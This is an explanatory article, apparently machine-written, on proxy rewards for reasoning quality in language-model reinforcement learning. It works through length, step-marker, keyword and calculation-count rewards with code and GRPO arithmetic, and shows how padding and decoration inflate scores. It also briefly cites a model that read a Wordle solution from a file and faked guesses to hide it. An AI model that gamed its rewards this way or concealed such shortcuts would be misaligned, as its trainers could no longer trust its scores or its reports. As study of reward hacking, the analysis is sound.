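# Proxy rewards for reasoning quality and how models game them through length and format

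## Reasoning text, rewards and proxies

A proxy reward for reasoning quality is a score used to train a language model in place of a judgement of how well the model reasons. Many such scores depend on features that a short program can count, such as the words, numbered steps or calculations in the reasoning. These scores take little compute and need no expert, but a model can learn to produce more of the counted feature without reasoning any better, which is a form of reward hacking.

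### Chain of thought and reinforcement learning

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Given a question, it can answer at once or write out some working first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues called this working a chain of thought and defined it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gives an example. Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three balls each. How many does he have now? A chain of thought might run "2 × 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 11" before the model answers 11.

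In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes several responses to Roger's problem. The responses differ because each token is sampled at random. A scoring rule assigns each response a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward responses less probable. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each response against the others to the same question. The algorithm uses only the rewards, so if the best-scoring response contains an irrelevant sentence about tennis, training makes that sentence more probable too.

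### Three ways to score a response

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a function of the question x and the answer y that equals 1 if a verifier accepts y and 0 otherwise. For Roger's problem, the verifier only has to compare the last number with 11. Training with a program as the verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

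A step-level reward, or process reward, scores the steps of the reasoning. In the textbook's notation it is a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one term for each of the T steps, and each term may depend on the question and all the steps so far. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had human annotators look for the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. A process reward model learns from labels like these to score new steps.

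A surface proxy is computed from the form of the text. It might be the length of the reasoning, the number of step markers (strings such as "Step 1:" or "First,") or the symbol density, meaning the share of the text that contains numbers, operators or calculations. Nothing in the computation depends on whether a step is true. Four possible responses to Roger's problem show how far apart the three kinds of score can lie:

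| Response | Outcome reward | Correct steps | Step markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 = 6. 5 + 6 = 11. Answer: 11. | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| 2 × 3 = 5. 5 + 5 = 11. Answer: 11. | 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 2 × 3 = 6. 5 + 6 = 12. Answer: 12. | 0 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Step 1: Read the question. Step 2: Find the key numbers. Step 3: Combine them. Answer: 12. | 0 | nothing to check | 3 |

A reward for step markers ranks the last response, which contains no reasoning and a wrong answer, above the other three. A reward for calculations handles that response better but cannot distinguish between the other three, since each contains two equations.

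### Why an answer check may not be enough

In the second response two errors cancel, and an outcome reward treats it like the first. Uesato and colleagues call this a trace error, meaning that the final answer is right but at least one step is wrong. They single it out because checking the final answer doesn't catch it. A teacher can automatically discard solutions with wrong answers, but a bad explanation of a right answer still reaches the student. *AudioRSI* (2026), on models that reason about sound, points out that a careful analysis and a lucky guess get the same reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes a similar point about models that guess an answer and then verify it instead of deriving it.

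How much this matters depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that invalid reasoning rarely reaches the right answer in mathematics because the space of possible solutions is so large. A lucky correct answer is much more likely when there are only two options to choose from.

Often there is no single correct answer to check, as with a proof or a piece of advice, so someone has to judge the argument. Even where an answer key exists, the outcome reward can be too sparse to learn from. If a weak model samples eight responses to a hard problem and all are wrong, they all score 0, and the algorithm cannot favor one that failed only at the last step over one that made no progress. When a response does succeed, its reward is a single number for hundreds of tokens and does not show which of them helped.

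Step-level scores would address much of this, but they require skilled human labor. After removing about a fifth of their data for quality, Uesato and colleagues had labels for 1,560 solutions to 530 grade-school problems, and their annotators had to understand each problem. Qualified annotators are harder to find for more difficult subjects. A program that counts occurrences of "Step" is attractive because it runs on millions of responses at almost no cost and gives different scores to eight wrong answers.

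### Reward hacking, padding and decoration

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance under the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If the policy can be any rule for choosing actions, including random ones, this condition holds only when the proxy is in effect a rescaled copy of the true reward, or when one of the two is constant.

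That makes nearly every usable proxy hackable in principle, so the definition does little to distinguish sensible proxies from silly ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from the behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing the proxy, which they call the base policy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. Their example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow. Among ordinary human drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy, but the relation can break down once the cars optimise for speed. If a designer rewards wrong answers and the model produces them, this definition does not count the result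 as hacking, because the reward was never a proxy for right answers.

If the true reward is accuracy, a model that learns to write three times as much and is right as often as before has not hacked the reward by this definition. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task. The broader sense suits surface proxies better, since they were meant to improve the reasoning and the extra text does not do so. In this sense, the model has hacked the proxy whether or not accuracy falls.

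Surface proxies are especially open to two forms of hacking, padding and decoration. Padding is text that lengthens the reasoning without helping to reach the answer, such as restating Roger's purchase four times or remarking that tennis balls are usually yellow. Decoration consists of markers, keywords or symbols that make text look like reasoning without adding any reasoning, as in the fourth response in the table or the line "5 = 5, therefore 6 = 6".

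Length by itself identifies neither. A response that first reaches 12 might check it by subtracting the 6 new balls, find 6 where Roger started with 5, and correct the answer to 11. This response is longer than the direct solution, but every line is useful. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether reasoning text contributes to the answer. The test cuts the chain of thought short at each token in turn, makes the model answer at that point, and compares the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full text. If 11 is as likely after the opening words as at the end, the words in between made no difference to the answer.

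The test can understate the value of checking. A check that confirms a correct result of 11 changes nothing, but the same habit would have corrected the response that reached 12. Text that doesn't help the model can also help a reader, so Yu and colleagues separately measure whether another model can recover the answer from the reasoning alone.

A model can pad or decorate its reasoning text without intending to mislead. Quan and colleagues put response length, formatting and keyword density under "output style gaming", and keep a separate category, deception, for strategic concealment. Their example of deception is a model that plays Wordle, reads the solution from a file and then fabricates plausible guesses to hide this. Padding can arise simply because some sampled responses are longer by chance, a length reward scores them higher, and training makes long responses more common. *Reward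 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) places the exploitation of surface features at the bottom of an escalating hierarchy that ends with tampering with tests and tools. Quan and colleagues are more cautious and warn against reading their own categories as a scale of severity, and padding can be defined without such a scale.

### The precedent of automated essay scoring

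Graders of school essays faced this problem in the 1960s. Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964, and he coined two terms in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967). A "trin" is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A "prox" is a measurement a computer can use to approximate that quality, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

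In Page's first trial, at least four teachers judged each of 272 high-school essays, and a program measured 30 proxes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none, average word length correlated with the teachers' judgements at .51, the number of commas at .34, essay length at .32 and the number of paragraphs at only .06. A weighted combination of all 30 reached .71. When Page applied weights from one half of the essays to the other half, the program agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with one another. The program largely ignored word order, as Page acknowledged, so shuffling an essay's sentences would have left most of its measurements unchanged.

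The pupils in that trial had no reason to add commas to raise a computer's score. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) tested what happens when writers do try to manipulate the score. The study used e-rater, the essay-scoring program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE). The researchers described e-rater to their recruits, including the cue words it searched for, and asked for essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. According to the team's summary in Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, 27 people wrote 63 essays. Of the 30 that their writers expected to score too high, 26 did. Of the 24 that they expected to score too low, only 10 did. Padding an essay by repeating the same paragraphs several times was among the tricks that worked best.

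As a baseline, a companion study in the same volume found that e-rater came within one point of human raters 93% of the time, on a six-point scale, for essays from about 1,700 prospective graduate students. On the trick essays, that agreement fell to about 65%, while agreement between human readers fell only from 99% to 92%. ETS later added flags that send repetitive essays to human readers. By 2014, the GRE used e-rater only to check a human score, and a second reader scored the essay if the two disagreed.

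Unlike Powers's writers, who had a description of the program, the seventh graders in *Essay Grading Goes Digital* (Manzo, 2017) had only their grades to go on, as a model in training has only its rewards. They soon worked out that certain predictable words and phrases earned good marks whatever the quality of the essay, and called the technique "schmoozing".

In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Les Perelman, a writing scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared how much of the variation in essay marks could be predicted from length under different time limits. The share was 40 to 60% for essays written in 25 minutes, about 20% with an hour, and 10% or less with 72 hours. The figures come from different tests and groups of students, so time was not the only difference. Still, they suggest that length can be a fair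 guide to quality under some conditions and nearly useless under others.

Perelman then worked with three undergraduates to build the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, reports submitting 38 such essays to the practice website for the GRE. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long. The experiment shows that an essay could get high marks without meaning anything, but it does not isolate the effect of length, because that count covers only the top scorers. ETS researchers responded with a detector for BABEL essays. Perelman replied that no student could have used the generator in an examination anyway, but that students do memorise long words and inflate their prose.

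A proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to game it. ETS has since found that e-rater scores AI-written essays higher than human raters do. E-rater's weights come from essays written by people, in which polished language usually accompanies good writing overall, but AI-written essays can be polished without having much of an argument.

### What each kind of evidence can show

One of the four kinds of evidence about surface proxies in language model training is a derivation, which uses the reward formula and the rule for updating the model to work out what training favours. A derivation can prove that padding raises a given score, but it can't establish whether a particular model will ever produce padding for training to reinforce.

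Statistics of model outputs can show whether long or heavily marked responses tend to be right under ordinary conditions, much as Page's correlations did for essays. But if a model writes more on hard problems and also fails on them more often, length will correlate with wrong answers even where the extra reasoning helps.

Researchers can train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with the proxy and one without, and compare the results. This gives the most direct evidence of what a proxy does, but only for one model, one set of problems and one choice of settings. The comparison also needs a measure of quality other than the reward, which is hard to find for reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that the true reward is usually unavailable for individual responses, so researchers infer hacking from held-out tests and probes.

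Finally, researchers can test a learned scorer by holding the content fixed and changing the form. They might submit the two-line solution to Roger's problem, then submit it again with three step markers and a paragraph of restatement added. Any systematic difference in score is then due to the form. Such a test can expose a weakness in the scorer before training, but only a training run can show whether a policy learns to exploit it.

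## How length, step markers and symbol density are scored

Most surface proxies take only a few lines of code, and a small problem is enough to compare their scoring rules. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 20 pencils. How many pencils are left? The right answer is 76. Here are four possible responses, with the final answer separate from the reasoning:

```
Terse response (final answer: 76)
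12 × 8 = 96, 96 - 20 = 76.

There are 12 boxes of 8 pencils, so the shop has 12 * 8 = 96 pencils. It sells 20, which leaves 96 - 20 = 76. To check, 76 + 20 = 96.

Numbered response (final answer: 0)
Step 1: There are 12 boxes of 8 pencils.
Step 2: 12 + 8 = 20 pencils in stock.
Step 3: The shop sells 20, so 20 - 20 = 0.

Decorated response (final answer: 10)
First, wait: 1 + 1 = 2.
Second, check: 2 + 2 = 4.
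Next, wait: 3 + 3 = 6.
Next, check: 4 + 4 = 8.
Finally, wait: 5 + 5 = 10.
```

The numbered response mistakenly adds 12 and 8 instead of multiplying them. The decorated response contains five true equations that have nothing to do with pencils. The four reasoning texts are 26, 133, 121 and 123 characters long, including spaces and line breaks.

### Length

The simplest length reward is a threshold. Swift's *Reward Function*, a documentation page for a model-training library, uses this one to show users how to write a reward of their own:

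```python
1.0 if len(completion) > 1024 else 0.0
```

Here `len` counts characters, and 1,024 characters is about 170 words of English. All four pencil responses score 0. Adding a short, irrelevant sentence to a 1,000-character response would raise its score from 0 to 1, and further padding would have no effect. The example's name, DummyLengthRewardFunction, suggests that it wasn't meant for serious training. Oumi, another training library, labels its own length rules as toys. One of them gives −|n − t|, where n is the number of words and t is a target, so any response of exactly t words gets the best possible score.

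A linear bonus is L/L_max, where L is the response length and L_max is the maximum length, so every added character is worth the same amount. If L_max is 2,000 characters, the full response scores 0.07, and writing it out twice raises the score to 0.13.

Another option is to reward any length within a fixed band. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 reward functions for grade-school mathematics. Automatic checks confirmed that each function was safe to run and returned a list of numbers, but did not examine what kind of text would score well. One function, thinking_length_range, gives +3 if the reasoning has between 100 and 400 characters and −1 otherwise. The terse response gets −1 and the other three get +3. Adding any 74 characters to the terse response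 would bring it into the band. Cutting a line from a 410-character derivation would raise its score by 4 points, even if the derivation needed that line.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, use a smooth curve instead. They argue that a very short response may lack essential steps, while a very long one may contain redundant or incorrect derivations. With x = L/L_max and a peak at x = p, the length reward is:

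```
R = 1 - (1 - x/p)²               if x ≤ p
R = 1 - 2((x - p)/(1 - p))²      if x > p
```

With the default p = 0.5, an empty response scores 0 and the reward rises to 1 at half the maximum length. It falls back to 0 at about 85% of the maximum and reaches −1 at the limit. A piecewise-linear variant gives 2x up to the peak and 3 − 4x after it.

With L_max again set to 2,000 characters, the full response has x = 0.0665, so x/p = 0.133 and R = 1 − 0.867² = 0.25. The decorated response is ten characters shorter and scores 0.23. The score rises whenever a response's length moves closer to the peak, whether by padding a short response or deleting text from a long one.

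Xin and colleagues combine the curve with a format check, which uses a symbolic mathematics program to test whether the output is well-formed mathematics. A response that passes gets R + 1, and one that fails gets R if R is negative and 0 otherwise, so a badly formatted response can't get a positive reward for its length. The check does not compare the answer with a correct one, so "0" and "76" both pass regardless of the correct answer.

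Other length rules do use the correct answer. The cosine reward moves in opposite directions for right and wrong responses:

```
R = b + (a - b)(1 + cos(πL/L_max))/2
```

Here a is the reward at zero length and b is the reward at the maximum length. In Swift, the reward for a correct response falls from 1.0 to 0.5 as it gets longer, which favours concise solutions. The reward for a wrong response rises from −0.5 to 0, which is meant to encourage more thinking on problems the model has not solved, but also means that padding a wrong response can raise its reward by up to 0.5.

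Another implementation, by d'Aliberti in *Source code for maxent_grpo.rewards.basic* (2025), gives wrong answers rewards from −1.0 to −0.5 and sets L_max to 1,000 characters by default. The code does not cap L/L_max at 1, so the cosine reward reverses direction once a response exceeds L_max. A correct response of 2,000 characters therefore scores 1.0, the same as one with almost no text.

Another rule in the same code scores each response by its length relative to the others in the batch. A correct response scores 0.5 if it is the shortest and −0.5 if it is the longest, and the score falls linearly with length in between. A wrong response is scored the same way but can't score above 0. Cutting out the working therefore raises the score of a correct response, as long as the final answer survives. One of the functions that Kimi K2 wrote, efficiency_vs_accuracy, uses a word limit instead. It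 gives +5 to a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning and smaller bonuses to longer correct responses. The full pencil response has 35 words when split at its spaces, and deleting its last line, the check, would leave 28 and earn the larger bonus.

Both libraries also offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the reward for the crudest padding. The code splits the text into overlapping runs of three words and multiplies the share of repeats by −1. Eight copies of the decorated response total 991 characters, almost exactly at the peak of Xin and colleagues' curve when L_max is 2,000, but they incur a penalty of −0.87. If each copy uses new numbers ("6 + 6 = 12" and so on), nearly every run of three words is unique and the penalty almost disappears.

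### Step markers, lines and keywords

Open R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, includes a function called reasoning_steps_reward. In d'Aliberti's compatible version, the core of it amounts to this:

```python
pattern = r"(Step \d+:|^\d+\.|\n-|\n\*|First,|Second,|Next,|Finally,)"
k = len(re.findall(pattern, text))
score = min(1.0, k / 3)
```

The pattern is a regular expression, a notation for describing strings of text. It matches "Step" followed by a number and a colon, a list number, a line that begins with a hyphen or an asterisk, and four transition words. Three or more matches give the full score of 1. The numbered response has three and the decorated response has five, so both score 1. The terse and full responses have none, so they score 0 even though they are correct.

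The text after a step marker does not affect the count. "Step 1: The moon is a pencil" scores the same as a correct first step, and swapping the contents of steps 1 and 3 does not change the score. The easiest way to raise the score is to insert three lines that each contain only a hyphen.

The function also counts some markers in ways users may not expect. The symbol `^` matches only the start of the text, because the code does not set the option that makes it match at the start of every line. A list numbered 1 to 3 therefore produces at most one match. It produces none if the response opens with the tag that marks the start of its reasoning, as d'Aliberti's format reward requires. A bold Markdown heading on a new line, such as `**Step 1:**`, counts twice, once for the asterisk and once for the words, so two such headings earn the maximum score. The function does not count "Third," or "Then,".

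The formula has spread beyond mathematics. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) train models to support clinical decisions about hospital patients, and they list min(1, k/3) as an optional reward, where k is the number of markers inside the reasoning block. Their standard reward omits this term and consists of two format terms and a rubric score between 0 and 1, based on a language model's check of the response against criteria written for the individual patient. If a developer added the step reward at equal weight, three bullet points would add as much reward as a perfect rubric score. Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview* also recommends a function named reasoning_steps_reward for encouraging step-by-step reasoning.

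A cruder way to count steps is to count lines. The function thinking_steps_count, which Kimi K2 wrote for Ahmadi and colleagues, can be condensed to two lines:

```python
lines = [s for s in thinking.split("\n") if s.strip()]
score = {0: -1, 1: 1, 2: 2}.get(len(lines), 3)
```

A reasoning block scores 1 for one non-empty line, 2 for two, and 3 for three or more. A missing or empty block scores −1. The terse response gets 1 and the other three get 3. Line breaks after "96," and "20" would raise the terse response to 3 without adding a word. Ahmadi and colleagues describe the function as counting distinct lines, but the code doesn't compare lines, so the word "pencils" on three successive lines also scores 3.

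Keyword counts apply the same approach to words that often accompany reflection, such as "wait" and "check". The score is the number of occurrences, k, capped at 20, or min(k, 20). If only those two words are counted, the full response scores 1 for "To check", and would score the same if the rest of that line were false or missing. The decorated response scores 5, and four copies of it reach the cap.

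A reward can also penalise particular strings. Kimi K2's thinking_no_answer_leak gives −1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the reasoning and +1 if it does not. This is meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning, but a derivation that arrives at 76 normally has to mention 76. Both correct pencil responses get −1 and both wrong ones get +1. Writing "seventy-six" or leaving out the last step would avoid the penalty.

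### Calculations and symbols

Rules for symbols usually begin with a pattern for a calculation. The simplest form in Ahmadi and colleagues' code is a number, an operator and another number:

```python
r"\d+\s*[+\-*/]\s*\d+"
```

Here `\d+` matches one or more digits, `\s*` matches any amount of blank space, and the square brackets list the permitted operators. The pattern stops before the equals sign, so it matches "12 * 8 = 96" and "12 * 8 = 5" equally well.

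The list of operators includes an asterisk but no multiplication sign, so the pattern misses "12 × 8" in the terse response and matches only "96 - 20". It would also miss "12 times 8", "12 boxes * 8 pencils" and any division written with ÷. It counts "12 * 8 - 20 = 76" as one calculation, because after matching "12 * 8" the search continues from the space after the 8, and no number remains before the minus sign. The same working written as two equations counts as two calculations. The pattern also wrongly counts "pages 10-12" and "open 24/7" as calculations.

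Kimi K2 used this kind of pattern in several functions. The function thinking_has_calc gives a bonus if the reasoning contains at least one calculation, 0 if it contains none and −1 if the reasoning block is missing. All four pencil responses earn the bonus. A response with no working could earn it by including "1 + 1" in its reasoning. Ahmadi and colleagues classify another function, numeric_reasoning_depth, as purely about process, meaning that it ignores whether the answer is right. Its code is in the project's repository, not the paper.

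A third function, step_by_step_accuracy, combines the count with the answer. A correct answer scores 2, plus 1 for a single calculation or 2 for two or more. A wrong answer scores −1, or 0 if the reasoning contains at least two calculations. This is close to a correctness gate, but a wrong response can still gain a point by including "1 + 1, 2 + 2". The terse response scores 3 because the pattern misses its multiplication. Replacing × with * would raise its score to 4, the same as the full response.

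Other things being equal, a count rewards longer texts, and symbol density corrects for this. Ahmadi and colleagues measure density as a share of lines, although they use it to inspect a trained model's outputs rather than as a reward. The terse, full and decorated responses all have a density of 1, and the numbered response has a density of 2/3. The drawback is that a line of explanation without a calculation lowers density. Deleting the numbered response's opening statement of the facts would therefore raise its density to 1. Running all three lines together would do the same, although that would reduce its line-count score from 3 to 1.

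Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, include a graded score for what they call the density of calculation steps. Despite the name, the thresholds apply to a number of steps and not to a share of the text:

| Reasoning block | Score |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0 |
| No step markers | 0.1 |
| 1 or 2 steps | 0.4 |
| 3 or 4 steps | 0.7 |
| 5 or more steps | 1.0 |

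Their description mentions both calculation steps and step markers, and the full response's score depends on which counts as a step. It scores 0.7 if a step is a match for the calculation pattern, but 0.1 if a step is one of Open R1's markers. The decorated response scores 1.0 either way. With the calculation pattern, adding two irrelevant sums would raise the full response's score from 0.7 to 1.0, while adding a sixth sum to the decorated response would not change its score.

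### The four responses side by side

The table uses a maximum length of 2,000 characters and assumes that every response has the correct format. For the graded step score, each match for the calculation pattern counts as a step.

| Rule | Terse, correct | Full, correct | Numbered, wrong | Decorated, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,024 characters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear bonus, L/L_max | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
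| Band of 100 to 400 characters | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rise-then-fall curve | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Step markers, min(1, k/3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Line count | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keywords, up to 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Answer absent from reasoning | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of calculations | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Share of lines with a calculation | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Graded step score | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
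| Calculations combined with answer | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule, which also checks the answer, ranks both correct responses above both wrong ones. The length threshold gives all four the same score, and the other length rules put the full response first or joint first. But the full response is only ten characters longer than the decorated one, so one more line of nonsense would put the decorated response ahead. These responses were invented to differ in form, so the table can't show how often the rules would misrank a real model's outputs.

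The scores also don't depend on whether the equations in the full response are correct. If its three equations became "12 * 8 = 69", "96 - 20 = 67" and "76 + 20 = 69" while the final answer stayed at 76, every equation would be false, but no score in the table would change. The length, number of lines and number of calculations would be the same, and the last rule checks only the final answer. Reversing the order of the three lines wouldn't change the scores either.

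### Adding a proxy to an answer check

Developers often add a surface proxy to other rewards, so its effect also depends on the size of those rewards. Ahmadi and colleagues add each candidate function to two format rewards and a score for the answer. An exactly correct answer gets 3, an answer within 10% gets 0.9, and a clearly wrong answer gets −1.5. If the candidate function is the line count and the format scores are equal, the terse response gets 3 + 1 = 4 and the numbered response gets −1.5 + 3 = 1.5, so the correct response stays well ahead. But a three-line response with the answer 80 instead of 76 gets 0.9 + 3 = 3.9, only 0.1 less than the correct one-line response.

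Chawla and colleagues' reward gives 4.0 points for a correct answer and 1.5 for a near miss, meaning an answer within 10%. Tags and format add up to 2.5 points, and steps add up to 1.0. In their example, a correct answer with no tags or step markers totals 4.1. By the same arithmetic, a near miss with perfect formatting and five steps scores higher, at 1.5 + 2.5 + 1.0 = 5.0. Most of its extra points come from the tags. When two responses are equally well formatted, a near miss can't outscore a correct answer through steps alone, because steps are worth at most 1.0 and the answer scores differ by 2.5.

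Line count matters more when a model gets every attempt at a problem wrong. If eight responses all miss the answer by a wide margin, each gets an answer score of −1.5 under Ahmadi and colleagues' scheme. If their formatting is also equal, line count alone determines their ranking, and a response with three lines beats a response with one line by 2 points, whatever the lines contain.

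## Why training exploits a score that is only correlated with quality

When every response in a group is wrong and their rewards differ only by a line-count bonus, the size of that bonus hardly matters under GRPO. The algorithm rescales rewards within each group before using them, so a bonus of 0.002 points can produce the same update as a bonus of 2 points.

### From rewards to updates

The developers of DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, introduced GRPO in 2024. It treats the G responses to one question as a group and converts the reward r_i of response i into an advantage:

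```
A_i = (r_i - mean(r)) / std(r)
```

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so an advantage of 1 means a response scored one standard deviation above the group's average. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, and the further the advantage is from zero, the more it pushes the probability up or down.

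In GRPO, adding the same number to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Ahmadi and colleagues found that three of the reward functions Kimi K2 wrote for them produced far worse models than training without any added function, and they blame aggressive penalty terms with no correctness gate. But raising the two scores of thinking_length_range from +3 and −1 to +4 and 0 would remove the penalty and leave every advantage the same. The 4-point gap between the scores is a likelier source of trouble, since it is almost as large as the 4.5 points between an exactly correct answer and a clearly wrong one in their scheme.

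### When the answers are all right or all wrong

Suppose the reward is r = c + λp, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is a surface proxy between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight of the proxy. If every response in the group is wrong, c is 0 throughout and the advantage becomes:

```
A_i = (λp_i - λ·mean(p)) / (λ·std(p))
    = (p_i - mean(p)) / std(p)
```

The weight λ cancels. If every response is right, c adds 1 to each reward and subtracting the mean removes it, so the result is the same.

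If four wrong responses contain one, one, two and three step markers, Open R1's rule, min(1, k/3), gives them p = 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The mean is 0.583 and the standard deviation is 0.276, so the advantages are about −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51, whether λ is 1 or 0.01. Training therefore strongly reinforces the response with three markers, although it is as wrong as the others.

In practice the cancellation isn't perfect. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.0001, the advantages shrink by about 3.5% at λ = 0.01 and by 78% at λ = 0.0001. The cancellation also requires the responses to tie on all the other rewards. If one response loses a format point for a missing tag, that difference enters the group's standard deviation and can be much larger than the contribution of a reward scaled by a small λ.

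Without a proxy, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no effect on the policy, because the rewards are equal and every advantage is 0. The proxy therefore has the most influence where the answer check provides no information. If the policy solves a problem with probability q, the chance that G independent samples are all right or all wrong is q^G + (1 − q)^G. Ahmadi and colleagues used groups of four, for which the chance is 12.5% when q is 0.5 but 66% when q is 0.1 or 0.9. With groups of 16, the 66% falls to 19%, but if the policy never solves a problem, every group is all wrong regardless of size.

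### When a group contains both

Now suppose that the first of the four responses is right and the proxy scores stay the same. The table gives the advantages for several weights:

| Response | p | All wrong, any λ > 0 | First right, λ = 0 | First right, λ = 0.1 | First right, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | −0.90 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 1/3 | −0.90 | −0.58 | −0.66 | −1.34 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.30 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
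| 4 | 1 | 1.51 | −0.58 | −0.50 | 0.45 |

At λ = 0.1 the correct response gets almost all of the encouragement, and the proxy only changes how strongly training discourages each wrong one. At λ = 1 the fourth response gets a positive advantage despite its wrong answer. In this group, its advantage turns positive at λ = 0.6, and above λ = 1.5 it outranks the correct response. In general, a wrong response outranks a right one when its proxy score exceeds the right one's by more than 1/λ.

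A small bonus is harmless in mixed groups, so a developer who checks it only on those will conclude that it is harmless in general. Reducing λ further does almost nothing to fix the problem in uniform groups.

### What a correctness gate changes

A correctness gate counts the proxy score p only when the answer is right, so the reward becomes r = c(1 + λp). In an all-wrong group, every reward is 0 and there is no update, which removes the incentive to raise p on wrong answers. In a mixed group, the wrong responses all tie and the proxy ranks only the right ones. With two right responses that have p = 1/3 and p = 1, two wrong ones, and λ = 0.1, the right responses get advantages of 0.94 and 1.06.

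When every response in a group is correct, the gate changes nothing. Four correct responses with the proxy scores above still get −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51, and λ still cancels. Such groups become common as the policy improves, rising from 0.01% of groups of four when the policy is right 10% of the time to 66% when it is right 90% of the time. So the gate mostly delays the pressure to pad until the policy is good at the task.

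Rewarding correctness is still useful because it can discourage padding that causes errors. If long responses start to reach the maximum length, for example, some groups whose responses were all correct will start to include wrong ones, and correctness then outweighs the bonus as long as λ is small. Padding that doesn't affect accuracy isn't discouraged in this way. Because the gate checks only the final answer, a correct guess followed by three irrelevant sums still receives the full bonus.

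A stricter option is to discard every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. The proxy would then affect training only in groups with both right and wrong answers, but it could no longer provide a signal on problems too hard for the policy, which is often why it is added.

### Dropping the division by standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO shouldn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, because doing so creates what they call question-level difficulty bias. When nearly all responses to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the rewards have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it gives that question extra weight.

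A surface proxy can make this effect extreme. At λ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the all-wrong group above is 0.028, so GRPO multiplies its reward differences by 36, compared with 2.4 in the group with one correct response.

Without the division, the advantage in a uniform group is λ(p_i − mean(p)). For λ = 0.1 the four values are −0.025, −0.025, 0.008 and 0.042, and halving λ halves them. A small bonus then has a small effect, but the direction of the push stays the same and nothing in a uniform group opposes it, so it can add up over thousands of groups. Common optimisers, including the AdamW optimiser that Ahmadi and colleagues used, also scale each step by the recent size of the gradients (the slopes that determine the update). If most recent groups were uniform, this scaling would partly undo the reduction in the bonus's effect.

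### How quickly a scored feature spreads

The advantage determines how strongly one update favours a feature, but its spread also depends on how often the policy already produces it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics for this. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of responses, and its rewards lie g standard deviations above those of the alternatives. Its average advantage is then g(1 − π), and the average for the alternatives is −gπ. Under GRPO each side gains weight in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage, so the log-odds L of the behaviour change at the rate:

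```
dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 - π)
```

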